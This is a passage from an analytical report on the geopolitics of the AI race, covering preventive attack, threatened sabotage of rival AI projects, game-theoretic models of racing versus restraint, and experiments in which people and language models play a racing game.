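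Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They cite a comparison between people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule out the possibility, but not a reason to think it likely. The sceptics have the better case for any AI whose abilities people can describe, because they can name the obstacles and believers have not shown how to overcome them all.

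Leaders may act on the fear anyway. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear weapons are about to become useless has the same motive to act as one that is right.

### Why a rival might attack first

A preventive attack is sabotage or war meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in 2006 why two governments might fight if the balance of power was about to shift, even if they had full information about each other and war would destroy things they could have shared.

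For example, suppose two countries dispute something worth 10 today and 90 over the rest of the future. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything and loses 10 in the war either way, so fighting is worth 40 to each. But one of them will soon have an AI system that raises its chance of winning a later war to 90 per cent.

Once the stronger country has the system, it could expect 71 from a war (90 per cent of 90, minus 10), so it would accept no less in a negotiation. That leaves the weaker country at most 19. Even if the stronger country also gave up everything at stake today, the weaker one would get only 29 by waiting, compared with 40 by attacking now.

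The stronger country would gladly promise its rival a bigger share later, because a war now would hurt it too. But both governments know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it had the system. Neither government is mistaken about anything, so better intelligence would not help.

In general, attacking now is better for the weaker country if

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *T* + 2*c*

Here *p* is its chance of winning a war now and *q* its chance later, *F* is the value of the future, *T* is what is at stake today, and *c* is the cost of war to each side. In the example, the left side is 36 and the right side is 25.

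The weaker country's beliefs about AI determine *q*. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival's system will shift the balance, the left side falls to 18 and waiting is the better choice. It would attack only if it put that chance above about 70 per cent. The decision also depends on the cost of war. If war cost each side 40 instead of 10, the right side would be 85, and even certain defeat in a later war would not justify attacking now.

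People who say that superintelligence will bring complete dominance are therefore giving rivals a reason to attack before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman think a country can race without seriously risking such an attack only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, the project stays secret, or its rivals think they could win. They find none of these reassuring. Someone who expects governments to race presumably thinks those governments understand the stakes, the project would probably be too large to hide, and a rival that expects to win must be close behind.

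Belief in a decisive advantage could instead make a rival hurry. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that each government would feel compelled to deploy an unfinished and unsafe system before the other did. On this account, both could race even if they understood that the technology might destroy them, because they consider losing worse.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

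Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of a preventive attack could help keep the peace. Each great power would make clear that it was ready to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a rival and secretly disrupting the training of its models, and eventually attack power supplies or bomb data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying to pull far ahead of the others.

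The proposal is attractive partly because it requires no trust. The threat of sabotage could deter a rival whether it was hostile or afraid, so a government would not need to know which.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, described changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

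Governments would first have to detect a dangerous project. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images don't show what kind of model is training inside. Suppose that 2 per cent of large projects are real attempts at dominance, and that a government's spies would flag 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. Only about a quarter of the flagged projects would be real attempts. A government that attacked every flagged project would usually hit an ordinary one, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

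The trigger for an attack is also hard to define. A nuclear test is a single event that other countries can detect, but AI may speed up AI research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the way engineers use AI to write code. Both countries might therefore have already crossed a red line set at "AI that improves AI", and to set a later one they would have to agree on how much improvement was too much.

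Even limited sabotage could escalate if the victim mistook it for the start of a war, and it might achieve only a delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz with Stuxnet, a program that used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. It damaged equipment, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

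Secret sabotage avoids some of that danger but makes a poor warning, because a developer whose training run fails may blame its own engineers and try again. Mueller argues that a victim cannot easily deter an attack by threatening to retaliate if it may not be able to prove who was responsible.

Mueller also describes how a country could make attacks less likely to succeed, by hiding its AI facilities or making them harder to damage. A rival could see these seemingly defensive steps as preparation for a bid for dominance, because the sabotage proposal works only if each country's projects remain vulnerable. During the Cold War, some supporters of arms control opposed missile defences around cities for the same reason.

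Improvements in cybersecurity could have a similar effect. If Anthropic is right that defenders will eventually have the advantage, secret cyberattacks on AI projects will become harder. Governments that still wanted to stop a rival would then have to rely more on physical attacks, which are more likely to start a war.

### How likely is a preventive war?

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think preventive conflict is likely, at one extreme and RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette at the other. Burdette and Hiwot Demelash argue in a 2025 working paper on AI and preventive attack that war is unlikely.

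Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt, each affecting a different part of Powell's calculation. Leaders have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, so they are unlikely to expect a large shift in power. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons, which makes war enormously dangerous. Neither seems likely to start one over data centres that appear to be doing nothing harmful.

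The first of these reasons is the most likely to weaken. Leaders who have watched AI find thousands of software flaws may take warnings about its future more seriously, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's labs would make the threat harder to dismiss. The United States was willing to risk nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, which threatened it much less than a rival's decisive strategic advantage would.

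Competition over AI might also help turn a dispute about something else into a war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims the island as its own. In a crisis there, fear of falling behind in AI might make an American or Chinese leader less willing to back down, even one who would never bomb a data centre without provocation.

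## When do models say that beliefs lead to racing?

Powell's calculation shows when a government might attack a rival that is about to pull ahead. Most formal models of the AI race leave out war and predict when a developer that fears losing will cut corners on safety. Their predictions differ, largely because they rest on different assumptions about how bad losing the race would be compared with losing control of the AI.

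### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

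A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how Musk wrote about DeepMind in 2016. Beliefs about a rival's intentions therefore enter the model through *e*, but every team has the same *e* and knows it.

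The teams may not know their own or each other's capabilities. The table applies the model's formulas to three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows every team's capability.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
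| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams nearly halves the danger when *µ* is 2. Adding three more teams makes a disaster likely regardless of what the teams know. This supports the worry that each new AI company makes the others hurry.

Knowing who is ahead, and by how much, can make a race more dangerous. Suppose every team knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead. The runner-up can overtake only by being at least 0.3 less safe than the leader. If enmity is 1, the runner-up will do this whenever it leaves any chance of success, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 and accept a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can stay ahead with a safety of 0.6. Teams that know nothing have less reason to take such risks, because no team can tell whether a small cut in safety would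 put it ahead.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. A weak team wins only if the others are weak too, so the race is fairly safe when capability matters much more than cutting corners (a high *µ*). When capability matters less and enmity is low, as in the third row, the race is safer if everyone knows every team's capability.

In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI researchers as close to knowing nothing about who was ahead, since nobody could tell which approach would work. Frontier developers now publish test results for their models, so they know much more about one another, although they keep some of their strongest models secret.

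### When luck matters

In that model the best score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth a great deal of risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. The payoffs and the choice of safety are the same, but a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *k*))

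where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the result. A race in which no state knows any state's capability, even its own, is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. When openness reveals a wide gap in capability, states compete less, but when it reveals that they are level, they cut safety drastically. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, openness was safer than secrecy when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

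They illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans discovered that they were slightly behind and hurried their own satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, though its neighbours had little means of joining one. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and have chosen not to race.

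Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of overrating a rival. The United States built over 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, which they suggest might not have happened if each side had known the other's strength. The example is imperfect because their model is about accidents during a weapon's invention, and the United States built most of those missiles after discovering that it had overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

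The model implies that overrating a rival is most dangerous when it makes a large lead look small. In a fully decisive race with an enmity of 1, a state that knows it is 0.8 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.8. If both states wrongly believed the lead was only 0.2, the leader would choose 0.2. But a state that overrates an equally capable rival could think it had already lost, and so take fewer risks. This is less likely in a secretive race, because a state that knows it is weak can still hope its rival is weaker.

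Beliefs about the technology matter as well as beliefs about the rival. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they hurried. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous. In 2023 they suspected that talk of imminent human-level AI was hype, but it looks much less likely to be hype now.

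States in the model can also differ in how much they mind a disaster. A democracy racing against an autocracy that is less concerned about disaster takes less care than one racing against another democracy. An American official who thinks Chinese developers are careless could therefore become less careful, even without thinking China is hostile.

### Do states understand the danger?

In all these races, competitors must take part and can choose only how careful to be. Katzke and Futerman instead let each state choose whether to race. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that states put survival first, and that their leaders are rational and understand what the technology could do. They adopt these assumptions because people who want to race hold them, and they try to show that anyone who accepts them should prefer restraint.

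The argument is that the sudden improvement that would make AI decisive would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Losing control of an AI stronger than any army would threaten the state that built it, and racing would also risk a preventive attack and a coup at home. Each side should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

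Their own paper contains an example of how this can fail. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building is the safer choice, because it carries a 10 per cent chance of ruin instead of 20. They would hold back only if they put the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

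That result depends heavily on what they think China would do if it won. If they considered Chinese dominance only a quarter as bad as extinction, and thought China equally likely to keep control, then holding back would be as bad as a 6.5 per cent chance of extinction (0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25)). They would then hold back, even though their forecast of Chinese behaviour had not changed.

The premise that leaders are informed is the weakest part of the argument. A leader can easily believe that superintelligence would be decisive without believing that it would be hard to control. Trump seems to be one example, since he wants to win the race but calls the warnings a hoax. Xi has called for human control of AI, but that does not show that he thinks a Chinese project would probably escape human control. But the planned talks on superintelligence suggest that both governments take the subject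 more seriously than they did.

Leaders must also think that their rivals understand the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that two rational states could trust an agreement simply because each knew that the other had no reason to break it. But an American president who understood the danger would have little reason to trust Xi if he thought that Xi did not. Assuming that states are rational is also a strong assumption, because a leader who cared more about prestige or re-election than national survival could reason well and still race.

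### When is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when a race would be a prisoner's dilemma and when it would be a trust dilemma. Two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

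(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. Accelerating is then worth an extra 2.4. If the expected harm from the extra danger is 2, both countries will accelerate whatever they believe about each other. If it is 3, they are in a trust dilemma.

The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once a rival accelerates, the other country gains no safety by holding back and always accelerates too. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, holding back might be worthwhile even against a rival that accelerated.

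In another version, countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives, so beliefs about timing matter. In the prisoner's dilemma where the danger lowers payoffs by 2, if a country earned 0.1 more in each period from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone, restraint would be stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one period was below 20 per cent. A leader who came to think AGI was close would therefore start racing, even with the same opinion of the rival. But a company that accelerates alone may well earn more before AGI arrives, and restraint would then depend on the threat that its rival would retaliate by racing later.

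*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a simpler model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, which is worth 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side wins 1 and the other loses 1. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. If the winner loses control, both sides lose *d*. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint if the chance of losing control is above

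1 / (1 + *d*)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for a trust dilemma is a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates they could easily be in a trust dilemma.

The essay was a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build a nuclear bomb without using it, but that building a superintelligence would be the same act as using it, so a country that waited would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of losing control is well over 50 per cent. In the essay's model, that threshold is roughly right if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and too high if losing control is much worse.

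The essay also points out that the dividing line does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so fear of a rival cannot turn this trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear does affect how much trust the dilemma requires. With a 20 per cent chance of losing control and *d* at 9, a side should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 56 per cent likely to build. If the harm from losing to the rival were 5 instead of 1, that limit would fall to 29 per cent. So the belief that China would use victory cruelly still makes racing more likely.

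This is why Aschenbrenner's objection is harder to answer than Ash's. Aschenbrenner expects any treaty to be unstable because one side could quickly break out of it and gain a lead of a few months, which might become permanent. The essay accepts that verification is the hard part. Someone who thinks cheating would be easy and losing would be terrible could agree that the race is a trust dilemma and still choose to race.

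Readers of the essay also objected that winning might be as good as extinction is bad if it meant control of the far future. Another objection was that a chief executive or president might hope superintelligence would stop them from ageing, which would make winning much more valuable to them than to their country. In the model, increasing the value of winning raises the dividing line, so leaders who expected such rewards would race at higher risks than their citizens would choose.

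Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. But in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Adding a risk of extinction to that model can make cooperation possible.

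### Four possible outcomes

The fullest recent model of a race between two states comes from Roussel and colleagues, who include a leader and a laggard. Each state chooses to race or to pause for the sake of safety. Winning safely is worth 1, and four other numbers determine the result:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much worse it is to lose than to win. The loser gets 1 − *W*, so it gets nothing if *W* is 1. *W* is larger if the winner is hostile or shares few of the benefits.
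- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
- The uncertainty about the prize, *σ*, determines how far the better-placed state can count on winning.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)). A state that races against one that pauses gets a boost, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that pauses and wins always keeps control.

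*L* is a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. With *σ* at 0.1, a state should pause if its rival pauses and *C* is above 5.18 × *W* × *L* − 1. If *C* is above 19.7 × *W* × *L* − 1, it should pause even if its rival races. The leader has a smaller *L*, so it is willing to pause at a lower *C*. These thresholds produce four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What each state prefers |
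|---|---|
| Both pause | The leader pauses whatever happens, and the laggard then prefers to pause too |
| Trust is needed | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
| Only the laggard races | The leader pauses whatever happens, and the laggard takes its chance to overtake |
| Both race | At least one state races whatever happens, and the other prefers to race in response |

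A change in beliefs about a rival's intentions can be enough to move from one outcome to another. Suppose two states are level, and both think that losing control would cost as much as a safe win is worth, so *C* is 1. At first each thinks the other would leave it nothing after a defeat, so *W* is 1. Later each comes to believe that the other would share some of the benefits, and *W* falls to 0.7. The payoffs to each state become:

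| | *W* = 1 | *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Race alone | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pause alone | 0.06 | 0.27 |

When *W* is 1, racing is better whatever the other state does. When *W* is 0.7, pausing is better if the other state pauses, so trust could prevent the race. Neither state's capability has changed, and neither has become more afraid of losing control. But both have to change their minds, because if only one does, the other still races, so the first does better by racing too.

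Even then, an agreement would be fragile. By the formula for trust dilemmas, each state with these payoffs should race if it thinks the other is more than about 15 per cent likely to race, compared with one third in the illustration at the start. If *C* were 3, this threshold would rise to 77 per cent. Here, a shared fear of losing control favours restraint much more than a slightly better opinion of the rival does.

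The model also complicates Anthropic's case for a large American lead. Suppose *W* is 1 and *C* is 2. Two states that are level are then in the region where trust is needed. If one leads by about 0.03 to 0.17, both race. If the lead is larger, only the laggard races, because it sees racing as its only chance, while the leader is confident of winning without taking risks. But if *C* is 5, a lead of more than about 0.08 makes both states pause. So a large American lead could help if China were very afraid of losing control, but could leave China racing alone if it were only moderately afraid.

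Greater uncertainty about the prize favours restraint. If *σ* doubled to 0.2, two evenly matched states with *W* at 1 would need a *C* of only 0.76, instead of 1.59, before trust could prevent a race. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins, even if both pause, so *σ* works more like the luck in Emery-Xu's model. This also means that their "moratorium" amounts to slow, perfectly safe development. A real ban, under which nobody won the prize, might be worth less to a state that expected to win.

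They acknowledge that the model gives both states the same *C*, while real leaders may disagree about it. One leader who dismissed the danger could be enough to start a race. For example, if two level states had *W* at 0.7, and one put *C* at 3 and the other at 0.5, the second would race regardless. If the first knew this, it would race too, despite its fears.

The authors argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024, which are better evidence about researchers and the public than about leaders. The authors also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked.

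### Doubt about capability and doubt about intentions

Most of these models treat capability or luck as uncertain, and a rival's intentions as a fixed number that everybody knows. Armstrong and colleagues represent those intentions as enmity, and Roussel and colleagues include them in the winner's advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe their own work as a study of uncertain capabilities, and note that much of the older research on arms races is about other things, such as how damaging a rival would find a war or how pessimistically states judge each other's arms.

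Using one number to represent intentions also combines two different fears. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that enmity can be high because the rival is an old enemy, or because the technology is so powerful that losing to anyone would be dangerous. Reassurance might reduce the fear of an old enemy, but would do much less for someone with Amodei's view of AI, who would find almost any rival's lead frightening.

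A state unsure whether its rival is hostile or fearful could use an average value of *W* instead. In Roussel's model, when two states are level and *C* is 1, trust can prevent a race only if *W* is below about 0.77. Suppose *W* is 1 for losing to a hostile rival and 0.6 for losing to a fearful one. If the state put the chance of hostility at 40 per cent, the average would be 0.76, just low enough for restraint to be possible. At 50 per cent, the average would be 0.8, and the state would race.

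But an average leaves out how differently hostile and fearful rivals behave. A hostile rival is worse to lose to and also more likely to race, so the outcome a cautious state fears most is more probable than the average implies. In a model with a fixed *W*, a state also has no reason to change its opinion of the rival after seeing what the rival does. Such changes of opinion start the suspicion in Kydd's model and the cycles of conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's.

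Each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs matter too. Suppose American officials think there is only a 10 per cent chance that China is hostile. That is below the one-third threshold, so they should hold back. But if they also think that Chinese officials put the chance of American hostility at 40 per cent, they would expect China to race out of fear even if it isn't hostile, and would race themselves. Even if the Americans knew that China was not hostile, they could still end up in a race that neither side wanted.

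Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that racing may persuade a rival, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint is no longer possible. A state that races because it expects its rival to race could then make that expectation come true. Models in which both sides choose once, at the same time, cannot show how one side's choice affects what the other expects.

Models that leave out intentions can also distort the advice about secrecy. Hiding capabilities can make a race safer if states are certain to race, but it gives them a reason to distrust each other if they are trying to keep an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention this drawback in a footnote. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to slow down but can keep their newest AI internal for a while. A longer delay before rivals see it lets a cheating company get further ahead,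 which makes cheating more tempting. The paper also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms watch each other's progress and the outcome depends partly on whether each thinks the other is rational.

Patell and Guest model a game in which one state is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, and only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. Because the other state is uncertain, it may attack before the first gains that advantage. A state that means no harm therefore has a strong reason to prove it.

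## How do people and AI models behave when they race against a rival?

Formal models show what a developer should do if it knows the payoffs and reasons well. Researchers have tested what people actually do by paying volunteers to play a simple racing game, and have since run the same game with AI models. No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a real race, and the volunteers were not chief executives or presidents. Using ordinary volunteers may matter less than it seems, since Kertzer found that political elites and ordinary people respond to experiments in fairly similar ways.

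### A race for two pounds

The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Nearly half of the players were South African, and their average age was about 28.

Each player represented a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company that was furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. They also earned a few points in each round:

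| Own choice | If the rival plays safe | If the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

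These rules give each player a strong incentive to play unsafe once. In a nine-round race between two players who always play safe, each earns 59 points. If one plays unsafe just once, that player wins outright and, with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, can expect about 103 points. If both play unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 27. Even a player who was certain that the rival would play safe would therefore have a reason to play unsafe. This makes the game more like the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which even the smallest lead wins, than like a trust dilemma.

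People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. From the second round on, both groups played unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which played unsafe 64 per cent of the time. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play, although the researchers had expected it to.

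### Falling behind and hitting back

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. After a rival played unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same more than doubled, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. In a second analysis, which accounted for how often each pair played unsafe overall, the link was much weaker and just missed statistical significance.

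Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. The paper takes its title from this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than the title makes it sound. The effect was clearest after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, but even then it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. After players had themselves chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was reversed. The researchers found both patterns by exploring the data after their planned predictions had failed, so a new experiment needs to confirm them.

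The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to play unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could collect the higher payments for unsafe development at no risk. A real company that is losing can still cause a disaster that harms others as well as itself. In the experiment, an unsafe company endangered only its own earnings, so the players never faced the shared danger that gives real rivals a reason to want mutual restraint.

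The experiment is also poor evidence about beliefs. The researchers asked players whether they had expected the rival to play safe or unsafe more often, but only in an open question after the race, when the players already knew what the rival had done. The researchers left the written answers out of the public data. During the race, each player could see the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk, so players had much less to guess about than a developer watching a secretive competitor does.

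The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to what a rival visibly does than of how they act on suspicions about what it intends. AI companies may also react to what rivals visibly do, and OpenAI's safety framework allows this, but each player in the experiment had only two minutes to decide and nobody to consult.

### AI models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

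GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but that doesn't mean it plays like a person. The researchers grouped 760 records of play by similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. People's games included all 11, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games, and two patterns, both beginning with a safe move on each side, covered nearly all the games played by the two Claude models.

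The models also differed in how they responded to danger. The table shows the share of unsafe choices that people and five of the models made at each maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
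| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted to the maximum risk even more sharply than the Gemini models did, playing unsafe almost every time when it was low and almost never when it was high. This was sensible, because when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who always play unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always play safe. When it is 90 per cent, they can expect only about 7.

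The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 chose next. The gap between the two players predicted GPT-5-nano's choices much better than the rival's last move did. Each model played against a copy of itself, so a cautious model rarely met a reckless rival. The study can't show whether Claude Sonnet 5 would stay cautious against a Gemini model.

Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four or five copies of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, which resembles the human tendency to take risks when behind. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85 per cent of the time regardless of its position. Adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play by either AI, although Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that more competitors make a race more dangerous. The payoffs and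 instructions also changed with the number of players, so these races do not isolate the effect of adding competitors.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and fairly old. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. The newer models may have understood the game better, but we cannot prove that from their moves alone.

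The instructions had the largest effect. Telling models to act as the boldest executive instead of the most cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's appetite for risk had made almost no difference. The models' choices are therefore weak evidence of what human leaders would do, but they matter if leaders ask models for strategic advice. An executive who described their company as bold could be advised to race and mistake that advice for an independent opinion.

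### Striking first out of fear

An older kind of experiment separates fear from greed more clearly. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave two players 1,500 yen each and a button. If neither pressed it, both kept all their money. If one pressed first, that player paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and the ability to strike back. The attacker did not receive the 1,000 yen, so a player who cared only about money and trusted the other had no reason to press. Almost half of the players pressed the button. When only one player had a button, and so had nothing to fear, 1 in 26 pressed it.

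This game is a trust dilemma. If both players press, each has an even chance of being first. A player who wants to keep as much money as possible should press only if the other is more than 18 per cent likely to press, according to the formula at the start of this report.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students but reduced the loss from being attacked to 500 yen out of 1,000, which raises the threshold to one third. Nineteen per cent pressed the button, compared with about 30 per cent in a similar part of the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the volunteers were different, but the formula predicts a drop when misplaced trust costs less.

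In the 2017 experiment, it made no difference whether the other player belonged to the same group, but the researchers had formed the groups by asking students whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Real nationalities can matter more. For *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) ran the game with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students, who knew only the other player's country. In this version, a player who was attacked lost everything. The researchers also asked the students to estimate what share of players from each country would attack them. The table compares their estimates with the threshold that the formula gives for their payoffs.

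| Players | Threshold for attacking | Expected from Americans | Expected from Chinese | Expected from Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 25% | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| Chinese | 20% | 46% | 34% | 45% |
| Japanese | 18% | 57% | 62% | 56% |

All three groups expected far more attacks than the threshold, even from compatriots, so nearly all should have pressed the button if they had cared only about money. Many did not, and Jing and colleagues suggest that fairness or morality may have held them back. Chinese students attacked Americans 12 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese. American students treated all three nationalities alike.

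Students who expected more attacks were more likely to attack. A rise of 10 percentage points in the attack rate they expected was associated with roughly 50 to 80 per cent higher odds of attacking. But the students reported their expectations after playing, so some may have exaggerated their fears to justify attacking.

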